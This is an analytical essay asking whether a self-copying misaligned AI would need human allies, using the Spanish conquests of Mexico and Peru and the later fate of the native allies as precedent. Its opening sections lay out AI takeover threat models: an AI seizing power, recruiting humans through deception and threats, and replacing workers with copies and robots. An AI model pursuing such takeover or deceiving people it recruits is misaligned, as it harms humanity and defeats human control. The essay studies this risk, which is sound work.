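# Would an AI that can copy itself need human allies, as conquerors did?

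## The question and how to judge it

When Hernán Cortés took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, in 1521, native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards in his army. Britain later held India largely with Indian soldiers. In both places the conquerors were too few to conquer and rule on their own, and the people they relied on could demand something in return, refuse to help, or rebel.

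Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) see a precedent here for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's governments and resources against human will. A few hundred outsiders overthrew an empire of several million people, and a new AI system would also start with little money and no territory. An obvious objection is that an AI system may not need allies as Cortés did, because anyone with enough computer chips can run many copies of it, while Cortés could not make more Spaniards. If the system can also operate robots, it may be able to do without people in a way that no human conqueror could.

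The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. How likely such a system is remains disputed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking AI, but he counts misalignment as a real risk with a measurable probability. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, leaves the likelihood aside and considers only whether AI systems could win if they tried, where winning means that they kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The question about allies can likewise start from the assumption that a misaligned AI exists and is trying to take over. The question is then what it would need from people and what they could get in return.

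Here, a copy is one running instance of an AI model. Developing a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies at once. Amodei expects millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says that number matches the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Cold Takes uses different assumptions, including a first human-level system in about 2036, and estimates that several hundred million copies could run for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Both figures are projections of how many minds could work at a computer. Amodei defines the model as having no body, though it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment.

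### Why the conquistadors came into it

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post for the research project AI Impacts, is the fullest statement of the comparison. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against a simple model of conquest, which he described in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Under that model, an AI that begins in a laboratory with few resources can take over only if it becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require godlike intelligence or technology.

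His counterexamples are the early sixteenth-century campaigns of Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans with him, and by 1513 he had seized the ports from which Portugal meant to control the trade of the Indian Ocean. All three men commanded a tiny share of the resources in the regions they attacked, knew little about those regions beforehand, and spent part of the time fighting or plotting against their own countrymen. Their technology was better than their opponents', but Kokotajlo thinks the gap was too small to explain the result. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. He guesses that they would have lacked the diplomatic and strategic skill that the Spanish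 and Portuguese had picked up in earlier conquests.

On this account, a conqueror doesn't have to be strong at the start, which is where the simple model goes wrong. Takeover is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies by winning, and takes them into the next fight. Kokotajlo puts the force at the final assault on Tenochtitlan at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish were roughly 1% of it or less. In the AI version, one group of humans with AI advisers fights another group without them. The first group wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress the people who don't.

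The three conquests show that a small force can succeed, but not how often such attempts do. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian, and he worked at first from encyclopaedia articles. He also chose men who had succeeded. He responds to the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that three such conquests from one small corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, which is a fair point but only a partial answer. When a listener at the talk asked about would-be conquistadors who had failed, he could name only some parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and he admitted that he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

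Some readers objected that Old World diseases accounted for much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo first added a caveat restricting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He also points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. If epidemics had already broken the Aztec and Inca states, a few hundred Spaniards might have managed with less help from allies, and that help would have mattered less than the number of allied warriors suggests.

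### The objection from copying

Kokotajlo cites the conquistadors' allies to show that conquest is easier than it looks. But needing allies also restrains a conqueror, who has to give them reasons to stay and may lose if they leave. The objection is that copying removes this restraint. If an AI can do with copies and robots what Cortés did with native warriors, the conquistadors' dependence on allies is no reason for comfort, and the analogy understates the danger.

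*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, contains a well-developed version of a related objection, though about human coup leaders rather than misaligned AI. It argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society, and that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because the ruler could replace strikers with AI workers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, if by then a copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Amodei makes a similar point about repression, which is that present-day autocracies need humans to carry out orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be.

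Both arguments assume a great deal. Forethought describes AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers entirely. It acknowledges that this is far beyond the systems of 2025. Given such machines, the conclusion more or less follows. But the argument doesn't cover the period before there are enough of them, when an AI might outthink people and still need them to lift, wire and repair things. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* also suggests that even an AI with copies and robots might want human help to win sooner if it were racing rival AIs.

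An AI that can run a million copies of itself can still take the route Kokotajlo described and recruit people wherever that is cheaper or quicker. Copying may change how much the AI has to offer them for their help.

### What gives a helper leverage

Leverage is what a helper can extract because the other side would lose something if the help stopped. Being useful is not enough for it. Four conditions have to hold:

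1. The help matters, in that the other side would do noticeably worse without it.
2. The other side cannot replace it cheaply.
3. The helpers can withhold it together.
4. They know what they are helping.

The first two have a long history in sociology. Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party depends more on another the more it wants what the other controls, and less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The weaker party can therefore improve its position by wanting less or by finding alternatives, two of the "balancing operations" that the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* take from his paper. An AI that built robots to replace human workers would be finding an alternative.

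An example with invented numbers shows how much the second condition can matter. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a conqueror who has a 20% chance of winning alone. Fighting alone is then worth 20. If an ally's help would raise the chance to 70%, fighting together is worth 70 before the ally takes a share. If the ally takes more than 50 of that 70, the conqueror does better alone.

Now a substitute turns up. It costs 5 and gives odds of 0.65.

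| How the conqueror fights | Odds of victory | Cost, leaving out the ally's price | Worth to the conqueror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
| With the substitute | 0.65 | 5 | 60 |
| With the ally | 0.7 | 0 | 70 |

The conqueror will now give the ally at most 10, the difference between 70 and 60. The ally fights as well as before and still offers the best odds, but the most it can ask has dropped by four fifths because the conqueror's outside option (the best result it can get without the ally) has risen from 20 to 60. The substitute had this effect despite being worse than the ally. For the same reason, we should expect human workers' bargaining position to weaken before robots can match them.

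The ally can also stay out of the war. If it would lose lives and harvests worth 12 by fighting, it will reject an offer worth 10, and the conqueror will use the substitute.

The same example illustrates the other two conditions. Suppose there is no substitute, so the help is again worth 50, but the ally consists of ten separate bands, and losing any one of them would lower the odds only from 0.7 to 0.69. A band bargaining alone can then ask for at most 1, so ten bands bargaining separately get at most 10 in total. They must be able to leave together to ask for anything near 50. And if the bands believe they are guarding a merchant's caravan, they will ask for a guard's wages, however much the conqueror would have paid.

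Conquerors often pay their allies from the spoils, after they have won. A conqueror who pays only in case of victory could promise an ally as much as 71 and still do no worse than by fighting alone, since a 0.7 chance of keeping the remaining 29 is worth about 20. But the ally has to trust someone who will no longer need it when the payment is due. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: nobody can rely on a promise whose maker will gain by breaking it later. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later betrayed their native allies, violating the treaties they had signed.

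### Two errors, and an order of work

Two shortcuts would each settle the question too quickly.

An AI could need people without having to bargain with them. Amodei observes that people already do many things for someone they have never met. A worker hired by an unknown client may do something the client cannot do without, yet have no reason to ask for more than the usual rate. Cold Takes expects AI systems to recruit human allies by deception and threats as well as by genuine promises, and only genuine promises look much like the bargaining that an ally with its own leaders and aims can do.

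An AI's ability to copy itself doesn't show that it needs nobody, because copying only multiplies what the model can already do. If one copy can't replace a failed electrical transformer, a million copies can't either unless they have machines to do it with, and for now people build and maintain those machines. Cold Takes describes a population of several hundred million copies that would still look for human allies. Those two ideas are consistent, whether or not the numbers are right.

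Both errors come from treating dependence as a yes-or-no matter, when it differs from job to job and can change within a few years. A sound judgement therefore has to start by listing the jobs that allies did for conquerors, of which fighting was only the most visible. It then has to consider what the allies received in return, since a large contribution with a small reward would suggest that allies had weak leverage even over human conquerors. Finally, it has to consider whether the dependence lasted or whether the conquerors managed to reduce it once they were in power.

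It is useful to apply the list to AI only after that, sorting the jobs into those that copies could do, those that would need robots, and those that would still need people. The next question is how long an AI would depend on people for the remaining jobs, because people would have far more room to act in thirty years than in eighteen months. The last questions are whether the human helpers would know what they were working for, and whether any deal they struck with an AI would hold once it could manage without them.

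## Listing the work that allies did for conquerors

Cortés's war against the Aztecs lasted from the spring of 1519 to August 1521. His expedition was nearly destroyed in September 1519 and again in July 1520, and it survived both times because the rulers of Tlaxcala, a native state, chose to help it. Historians agree on the main events but disagree about the numbers and about whether Cortés or the Tlaxcalans directed the war.

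### The war of 1519 to 1521

Cortés landed with about 500 men, in defiance of the governor of Cuba, and going back would probably have meant execution. He had his ships run aground because, as he explained in his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, he feared that his men would otherwise sail away and leave him almost alone. In late August he marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 200 porters and 50 warriors from the Totonacs, a people of the Gulf coast who paid tribute to the Aztecs. These figures come from an article on HistoryNet.

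Cortés marched into Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king. The Aztecs had been at war with Tlaxcala for nearly six decades and had by now encircled it. The Tlaxcalan army ambushed the Spaniards, attacked again over the following days, and then sent 10,000 warriors against their camp by night. The Spaniards drove off each attack with guns, crossbows and horsemen, but about 50 of their 300 men died and most of the rest were wounded. Hassig judges in *Xicotencatl*, a study of the general who led these attacks, that Cortés was by then bound to lose. But the four kings ordered their general to stop, and on 23 September they received the Spaniards as allies.

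Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan, seized the emperor Moctezuma and ruled through him. In 1520 he defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and took its survivors into his own army. The people of Tenochtitlan soon rose against him, and he fled the city by night. According to Walker, who writes for the Warfare History Network, Cortés put his losses at 154 Spaniards and 2,000 allies. Hassig counts more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans dead by the time the survivors got back to Tlaxcala. The counts may cover different days, but Cortés also had an obvious reason to report low Spanish losses to his king.

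Tlaxcala took the survivors in. Its kings renewed the alliance but demanded more in return, including lordship over three neighbouring cities. That autumn smallpox, which the second Spanish force had brought, spread through central Mexico. It killed Moctezuma's successor and Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan king who had most favoured the Spaniards. In late December Cortés returned to the Valley of Mexico with Tlaxcalan troops and won over a faction in Texcoco, one of the three cities that controlled the Aztec empire. Meanwhile the Tlaxcalans were cutting timber for thirteen brigantines, small warships for the lake around Tenochtitlan.

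The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. On 30 June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies then went home. Hassig points out that nobody punished them for leaving, since support in Mesoamerican warfare often shifted with who was winning. The allies returned in large numbers in July, when the defenders, hungry and sick, were retreating into a single district. The city surrendered on 13 August.

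### How many allies there were

Kokotajlo's figures for the siege are fairly consistent with other estimates. Cortés wrote of more than 80,000 allies in a single action on one of the causeways into the city, in a letter reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spanish at less than 1% of the besiegers, with about 1,000 Spaniards present at the end. The historian Matthew Restall estimates there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard, according to a Kirkus Reviews article on his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*.

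| Estimate | Native allies | Spanish share of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés's letter, from the American Historical Association | More than 80,000 in one action | 1.2% or less* |
| Kokotajlo | 80,000 to 200,000 | 0.5 to 1.2%* |
| Restall, from Kirkus Reviews | 200 for each Spaniard, so about 200,000* | 0.5%* |
| Oxford University Press | No total | Less than 1% |
| HistoryNet | No total | At most 1% |

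*Calculated here for 1,000 Spaniards.

Nobody took a reliable headcount, and these estimates probably go back to the same few chronicles. The conquistadors wrote in the hope of getting land and money from the Crown, so they exaggerated their deeds and the odds against them. But even if Cortés's count of his allies was ten times too high, they still outnumbered the Spaniards by eight to one.

The size of the opposing army is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo gives the Aztecs 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, which would mean the besiegers may have been outnumbered. Restall thinks the besiegers outnumbered the defenders by four or five to one. If Restall is right, Cortés would have needed skill to help assemble the coalition and hold it together, but much less to win the siege once he had it.

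### The jobs behind the fighting

The usual mistake is to stop at the warriors. In September 1519 Cortés was running out of food and ammunition as well as men, and more swordsmen would have made the first of those shortages worse. Native people did at least seven jobs for the Spaniards:

- fighting
- carrying and building
- supplying food
- interpreting and intelligence
- shelter after defeat
- governing and tax collection
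- political legitimacy

The Spaniards and their allies needed each other in battle. Armies in central Mexico tried to break the enemy's line and pour through the gap, which was hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns and crossbows could open the gap, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit it, while the Tlaxcalans had enough men. In the final battles, the Tlaxcalans hid a few Spaniards in native dress among their own troops until the Aztecs had committed themselves to an attack. Without such partners, the Spaniards would probably have lost. In their earlier battles against Tlaxcala, they repeatedly broke up the enemy's formations and were still losing.

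Mexico had no draught animals or wheeled vehicles, so people had to carry everything the army used. The four light cannon alone weighed at least 2,000 pounds and would have needed some 40 porters. The brigantines took far more labour. Fitch (2004), in *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, explains that Cortés had seen how easily the Aztecs could trap him by destroying the bridges on the causeways, and that they had destroyed his earlier ships. So he had the new ones made in Tlaxcala, in pieces that porters could carry overland to the lake. Hassig says that the project depended on massive Tlaxcalan labour. Without the ships, Aztec canoes would have kept control of the water, and Cortés would have had to fight his way along narrow causeways under attack from both sides. By his own account, he could not have taken one particular Aztec defence without loss if the brigantines had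 not been there.

The party that marched inland carried too little food for the trip. It numbered about 550 people, including the porters, and each needed more than two pounds of maize a day. HistoryNet estimates that half the porters carried food, about 5,000 pounds in all, which was less than five days' supply for a two-week march. Towns along the way fed the army, including some that paid tribute to the Aztecs. In Tlaxcalan territory the deliveries stopped, and within days the Spaniards were raiding for food and many of the men were demanding to go back to the coast. The Tlaxcalans could have surrounded them briefly and defeated them without another attack. Later, as allies, the Tlaxcalans supplied food themselves.

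Interpreting was the one job that depended largely on a single person. Malintzin was an enslaved woman whom a Maya community on the Gulf coast gave to the Spaniards in 1519. She spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of both the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans. At first a Spaniard who had learned Maya as a castaway translated her words into Spanish, and later she learned Spanish herself. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, reproduces a Tlaxcalan picture of her mediating between Cortés, on horseback, and the people bringing him provisions. Without her, Cortés could still have fought the Tlaxcalans, but he would have struggled to agree terms with four kings who disagreed among themselves. He might eventually have found another interpreter, but in September 1519 he had very little time. The Spaniards could hardly do without her, yet she had little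 leverage over them because she had no army or city behind her and nowhere safe to go if she refused.

Many more people supplied the intelligence. Carballo says the Tlaxcalans contributed knowledge of the country and of local methods of war, as well as warriors and food. A newcomer could learn such things only slowly, and Cortés misread a good deal on his own. After beating a Maya army of mostly conscripted commoners, he expected similar armies inland, where the soldiers were professionals.

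Cortés's army needed shelter only once, in July 1520, after it had fled with heavy losses. Tlaxcala gave the men somewhere to recover and prepare another campaign. If its kings had turned them away, the expedition would very probably have ended there. Spanish conquest might still have continued, because Spain could have sent another expedition. More ships kept arriving, and HistoryNet estimates that later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold.

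The Spaniards needed even more local help to govern than they had needed for the siege. When Tenochtitlan fell, about 1,000 of them were nominally in charge of an empire of several million people. They mostly left native rulers in place, worked through local nobles, and took over the existing systems of tribute and compulsory labour. They had far too few soldiers to garrison the whole empire instead. Even the Aztecs, who could field many tens of thousands of troops, had not tried that, because it would have tied down their army. Without native officials, the Spaniards would have held the capital but collected little from the country around it.

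The political legitimacy that allies provided is harder to see in the record. The best example is Texcoco, where Cortés backed a nobleman called Ixtlilxochitl while the legitimate king, Coanacoch, was in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with troops loyal to him. Men from Texcoco could then fight Tenochtitlan under a leader of their own, and Cortés gained soldiers, supplies and a secure base near the lake. Without a local claimant to support, he would probably have had to besiege Tenochtitlan with a hostile city behind him. Ixtlilxochitl also depended on Cortés. Hassig thinks Coanacoch's supporters might have driven Ixtlilxochitl's faction out if the Spaniards had left.

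Cortés could not take any of this help for granted. When the people of Xochimilco came over to him during the siege, he told them to be ready to attack in two days, which would show him whether they were true allies. Fitch's *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan* (2004) includes the letter in which he says this. The departures after 30 June affected the siege more than any single ally's doubts, but they did not end it, because the defenders were still starving and the allies came back within weeks. If tens of thousands of them had stayed away, the Spaniards would have had to hold the causeways with a much smaller force, and the outcome would have been far less certain.

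### Peru and Yucatán

The Spaniards also had local allies in Peru, which suggests that Mexico was not a special case created by Tlaxcala's long war with the Aztecs. The Huanca of the central highlands and the Cañari of what is now Ecuador had both come under Inca rule, and both fought on the Spanish side. Their help mattered most in 1536. The Spaniards had been governing through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped, raised a rebellion and besieged about 200 of them in Cuzco. Restall thinks the siege would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces there without their Andean allies.

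Estimates of how many allies the Spaniards had vary widely. A common figure is 30,000, made up of Huanca, Cañari, Chanka and Chachapoya. Restall gives fewer than 1,000 at first and more than 4,000 later, after two of Manco's brothers and other Inca nobles had changed sides. His figures imply about 20 allies per Spaniard later in the siege, a tenth of his ratio for Tenochtitlan, but he still considers the allies decisive.

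The Spaniards also lost the support of a native ruler's authority when Manco revolted against them. Kokotajlo recounts that Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although they failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards needed several more decades to secure the country.

Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow and may have looked for allies for that reason, so Peru is not a fully independent check. In Yucatán, by contrast, the Spaniards searched for a rivalry like the one between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs and didn't find one. They had to settle for a series of often unreliable alliances with local noble families, each of which controlled a small area, and according to Restall they never gained control of the whole peninsula. This was presumably due in part to the lack of a single empire to capture, but it is also what we would expect if conquest depended on finding allies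 who could deliver a large territory.

### Who used whom

In the traditional story, Cortés played the native states off against each other. Kokotajlo's account, which stresses diplomatic skill, is a version of this. Many historians now credit native leaders with a larger role. The Publishers Weekly review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, an earlier book by Restall, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives. A HistoryNet article goes furthest, calling it "a Tlaxcaltec victory for which the Spaniards took credit". The article follows Hassig's account closely and recommends his books, so it adds little independent support.

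The first evidence of the Tlaxcalans' importance comes from September 1519, when Cortés had asked for peace and failed to get it. Only the Tlaxcalans could stop the fighting, and they had good reason to. They were perhaps two decades from defeat by the Aztecs, and their own losses had just shown them what Spanish weapons did to a line of infantry.

Hassig's second piece of evidence is the city of Cholula, where Cortés massacred the nobles in October 1519. Cortés's side claimed to have uncovered a plot involving a hidden Aztec army, but Hassig doubts that such an army could have reached the city in time. He also notes that Cholula was not on the route to Tenochtitlan and had recently switched its alliance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. He thinks the Tlaxcalans probably sent Cortés there to test him and get rid of an enemy on their border. The attack fit their interests very well, but Hassig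 infers their role from those interests and has no record of them asking for it.

The Tlaxcalans also disagreed among themselves about the Spaniards. Two of the four provinces held most of the power. Maxixcatl ruled one, and an old, blind king ruled the other. The king's son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded the confederacy's army. He led the attacks on the Spaniards in 1519 and ignored four orders to stop. He gave in only when Maxixcatl's troops and those of a neighbouring ally withdrew, which left him too few men to win. When the Spaniards returned as fugitives in 1520, he argued against renewing the alliance and lost again.

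In the spring of 1521 Xicotencatl brought an army, reportedly of 60,000 men, to join the siege. By the usual account he slipped away to Tlaxcala that night without his troops, and Cortés had him seized and hanged for desertion. The rulers of Tlaxcala accepted the execution. Colonial writers called him a traitor, but Mexicans later came to see him as a hero of resistance. El Reportero's *Indigenous warrior remembered 505 years after his death* (2026) describes the ceremonies that people in Tlaxcala held in May 2026 for the 505th anniversary of his death.

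Hassig rejects both versions. Xicotencatl had his best chance to break the alliance in the months between Maxixcatl's death and his own, and there is no record that he tried. The tens of thousands who left the siege a few weeks later went unpunished. Cortés, who wrote soonest after the events, mentions neither the desertion nor the execution, and the most detailed account dates from almost sixty years later. Hassig concludes that Cortés and a rival Tlaxcalan commander wanted to get rid of Xicotencatl and used desertion as the excuse. The difference in punishment is strong evidence that the official reason is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the two men plotted together. Hassig's reconstruction of that night is a careful guess.

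We can learn more about leverage from the timing of Xicotencatl's hanging than from his motives. Cortés could hardly have hanged Tlaxcala's leading general in July 1520, when Tlaxcala was feeding and sheltering him. By the following spring he had other strong allies in Texcoco, the timber for the ships had arrived, and most of Tlaxcala's soldiers were in his camp instead of at home. He still needed very large numbers of native allies, but he depended much less on Tlaxcala in particular.

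Each side used the other, but the advantage shifted from the Tlaxcalans to Cortés. In 1519 the Tlaxcalans could decide whether he lived, and in 1520 they could demand more for their help. By 1521 he could kill one of their leaders and still keep their army. Carballo explains in the Oxford University Press article that a victorious state in central Mexico normally collected tribute and let the defeated run their own politics, religion and economy. The allies mistakenly expected something similar after the Aztecs fell, but Spain was beginning to build an empire that would rule directly.

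## Measuring what allies gained in Spanish America

Writers on AI who use the conquest of Mexico as a precedent disagree about what happened to the native allies afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote that the Spanish betrayed them. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that all the allies ended up "gradually being subjugated". *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* claims instead, without giving a source, that they received substantial long-term benefits, and suggests that an AI might therefore keep its promises to human helpers.

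Shulman's view is closest to the record, but the decline took most of a century. In the meantime, Tlaxcala won some real concessions, and it was still a separate province near the end of Spanish rule. Other allies did much worse, and within Tlaxcala the nobles gained far more than the commoners, who did most of the fighting and carrying.

### What Tlaxcala won

When the Tlaxcalans later asked the Crown for rewards, they said that Cortés had promised to free them from tribute and give them several towns. They had a reason to overstate the terms, but some such promise is plausible, since in July 1520 Cortés had a beaten army and nowhere else to take it. Tlaxcala never received the towns, and its neighbours Cholula and Huejotzinco kept separate governments under the Spanish.

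Tlaxcala got royal decrees instead. In April 1535 Charles V gave it the title of city, and that year he also promised that the Crown would never hand the province over to anyone else. The promise was worth more than the title because it kept Tlaxcala out of encomienda. An encomienda entitled one Spaniard to a native community's tribute, and at first its labour, in return for protecting the community and having it taught Christianity. According to *An Alternative to Encomienda* (1979), colonists in the early decades wanted the Crown to distribute all Indians in hereditary encomiendas. Most of the other peoples who had fought beside Cortés were assigned to individual Spaniards for a time.

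The decrees are most misleading about tribute. The historian Charles Gibson finds that the Tlaxcalans' exemption never took effect and that they paid year after year from 1521 (*Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, a summary of the research behind his 1952 book *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century*). In practice, they had a low rate. For decades the province owed the Crown a fixed 8,000 fanegas of maize a year, or roughly 12,000 bushels. Huejotzinco, which was much smaller, complained in 1560 that it owed 14,800 pesos as well as maize.

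Tlaxcala also governed itself through a native town council. The four hereditary rulers sat on it alongside elected officials, and the offices rotated among the rulers' four head towns, or cabeceras. Around 1550 the council was vigorous and defended the province against Spanish intruders, and the nobles who ran it kept much of their old authority over commoners. Few Spaniards lived nearby, and most of those were in the city of Puebla.

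Gibson points out that the Crown granted nearly all of the council's privileges in answer to petitions, and that Tlaxcala sent very detailed ones. Its representatives in Madrid told Philip II that their ancestors had helped the Spaniards and that the province deserved a reward for it. According to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, the Tlaxcalans expected a higher rank in colonial society because they had given Cortés warriors, food, porters and guides.

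The best-known of these petitions is the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a large painted cloth that the council ordered around 1552. It shows the province's part in the conquest scene by scene. The lords of Tlaxcala greet Cortés with food and gifts, and their warriors then fight beside the Spaniards across Mexico. The painters left out the battles of September 1519, in which Tlaxcala had nearly destroyed the expedition. Gibson sees this omission as part of a pattern in which the Tlaxcalans reshaped their history to suit each request. The Lienzo is therefore good evidence of what they wanted from the king, but not of how the alliance began.

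The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes the Tlaxcalans as still reminding the Crown of their loyalty over the centuries after the conquest, and includes a document on their privileges dated 1732 to 1808. The privileges must have been valuable for the Tlaxcalans to keep paying for scribes and voyages, but the need to defend them for two hundred years suggests they weren't secure.

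### Privileges on paper

Gibson thinks historians have exaggerated the effect of the privileges on life in Tlaxcala. Many were only honours, and others were not observed or lasted only briefly. One decree excused Tlaxcalans from labour drafts outside their own province, but they still worked in the Atlixco valley and on Puebla's cathedral, as their neighbours did. Gibson also flatly rejects some writers' claim that the privileges saved Tlaxcala from the population collapse that the rest of Mexico suffered, since royal decrees could not make anyone immune to epidemics.

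The surviving documents also make the privileges look bigger than they were. Most of those from sixteenth-century Tlaxcala are lawsuits, ordinances, grants and licences, which record what the king conceded but contain little about whether a farmer outside the city ate better or worked fewer days as a result. Gibson admits that almost nothing is known about daily life there. His argument is stronger where he can compare a decree with a later record of the tribute or labour that Tlaxcala supplied despite it.

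He also had the impression that the Tlaxcalans sometimes came close to exploiting the Spaniards, but he means the nobles. The council's authority rested partly on tribute and services that commoners owed their own lords on top of what they owed the Crown, so a privilege that strengthened the council could leave a commoner no better off, or slightly worse off. For noble families, the benefits could last for generations. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes how don José, a member of the Salazar family, needed to prove his good lineage to obtain a licence. A Spaniard would have cited noble ancestors in Spain, but don José hired a scribe to consult Tlaxcala's registry of nobles, which confirmed his descent from a native lord.

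Any measure of what the alliance gained should also exclude what native people got without it. Nearly all native communities had a town council, so Tlaxcala would probably have had one even if it had stayed neutral. The historian James Lockhart explains in *Complex Municipalities* that native states below the level of the Aztec empire survived the conquest in recognisable form, and that many lasted to the end of the colonial period or beyond. The Spaniards built their rural institutions on these states, including those whose rulers had not helped Cortés.

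Tlaxcala was unusual in holding together as a whole province. Martínez Baracs (1998), in *El gobierno indio de la Tlaxcala colonial 1521-1700*, argues that its privileges secured its political continuity and, to a large extent, its territory, though they did not spare it the general fate of native governments in New Spain, as the Spanish called Mexico. In many other places, subject towns broke away from the old centre, often with Spanish help. Tlaxcala survived similar attempts, including one in 1654 to detach the town of Huamantla. When the Crown reorganised New Spain into larger districts called intendancies in the late eighteenth century, Puebla failed to absorb Tlaxcala, despite being far richer and more important.

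This gain was real and lasted more than 250 years, but it was much less than the Tlaxcalans had before 1519, when they were poor and under siege but independent. The Aztecs would probably have conquered them within a couple of decades, so life under Spain may have been the better of two bad prospects. Even that is hard to judge because of the epidemics, which would have come with the Spaniards whichever side Tlaxcala had taken.

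### Allies who got less

Huejotzinco also fought for Cortés, and its experience suggests that service alone earned little. On 30 July 1560 its council wrote to Philip II in Nahuatl to ask for relief from tribute so heavy that the council feared the city would disappear. The council said the city had received the Spaniards willingly and without a fight. Its rulers had gone to war in person, and its people had fed and clothed the Spaniards, carried the wounded on their backs, and supplied wood and pitch for the brigantines. They had later joined campaigns as far away as Guatemala. The council added that the Tlaxcalans had often run away in battle.

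Huejotzinco's petition is no more neutral than the Lienzo, since the town had every reason to belittle a rival for the king's favour, but its basic claim to have been an ally is sound. Gibson notes that soldiers from Huejotzinco, Chalco and elsewhere joined the Spaniards in almost the same way as the Tlaxcalans, and differed from them only in number. Even the Aztecs fought for the Spaniards in later wars, after their defeat. Gibson attributes Tlaxcala's special reputation largely to how well it used its history. But better petitions do not explain the whole difference in treatment.

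Tlaxcala was also much larger than Huejotzinco and had sheltered the Spaniards when they were weakest. The 1535 promise gave Tlaxcala's later petitions a legal basis that Huejotzinco lacked.

The Huanca of Peru, who had helped the Spaniards against the Inca, sought repayment through the royal court in Lima. In 1558 and 1561 their lords presented accounts of what they had supplied from 1533 onwards, recorded on quipus, the knotted cords that Andean officials used for records. The accounts covered porters, soldiers, maize, llamas and cloth, and separated what the Huanca had given from what Spaniards had looted. Felipe Guacrapáucar, a lord's son, took his family's case to Spain and came back with a coat of arms and other honours. The Huanca's valley stayed in encomienda, and there is no sign that the Crown ever paid for the goods.

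The Huanca accounts are unusually good evidence of what an ally contributed. They also show that a precise record of past help is of little use to an ally once the help is over, because the ally can no longer take it back.

### The losses after 1550

In Gibson's account, the people of Tlaxcala were at war with the Spaniards in 1519. Around 1550 the two sides seemed to agree on almost everything, but by 1600 the native government was in crisis. The change after 1550 came largely because epidemics had killed much of the native population while Spaniards and people of mixed descent had multiplied, leaving fewer workers for more masters.

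Land grants to Spaniards multiplied in Tlaxcala despite royal orders against them, and the newcomers' cattle trampled native crops. Commoners could no longer pay their lords, so the lords could not pay the royal tribute, which had meanwhile gone up. Spanish authorities jailed members of the council for the debt, and the native government stopped working for months at a time. The old low rate offered little protection, since each household owes twice as much of a fixed bill when half the households are gone.

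Gibson also counts it as a loss that governors in the early seventeenth century were of mixed descent and often came from outside Tlaxcala. Their outside origins are stronger evidence of a loss than their mixed descent. Martínez Baracs points out that many people connected with the council already had mixed ancestry by the middle of the sixteenth century, when the council was at its strongest. In practice "Indian" meant somebody who belonged to the native system of government, whatever their parentage.

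In Peru, one official did much of what had happened piecemeal in Mexico. Francisco de Toledo, viceroy from 1569 to 1581, moved more than a million people into new planned towns, where priests and tax collectors could reach them. He required most tribute to be paid in silver and organised a rotating labour draft that sent some 13,000 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí. The Huanca had to send men to the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Toledo also gathered testimony, beginning in the Huanca's valley, that the Inca had been usurpers who appointed local lords as they pleased. This implied that the Crown could appoint and dismiss the lords too.

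The allies may still have won something. A Tlaxcalan noble born in 1525 could have spent his whole career on a council that largely ran its own affairs, though his grandson would have inherited the same decrees but a much weaker council.

### Why some privileges lasted

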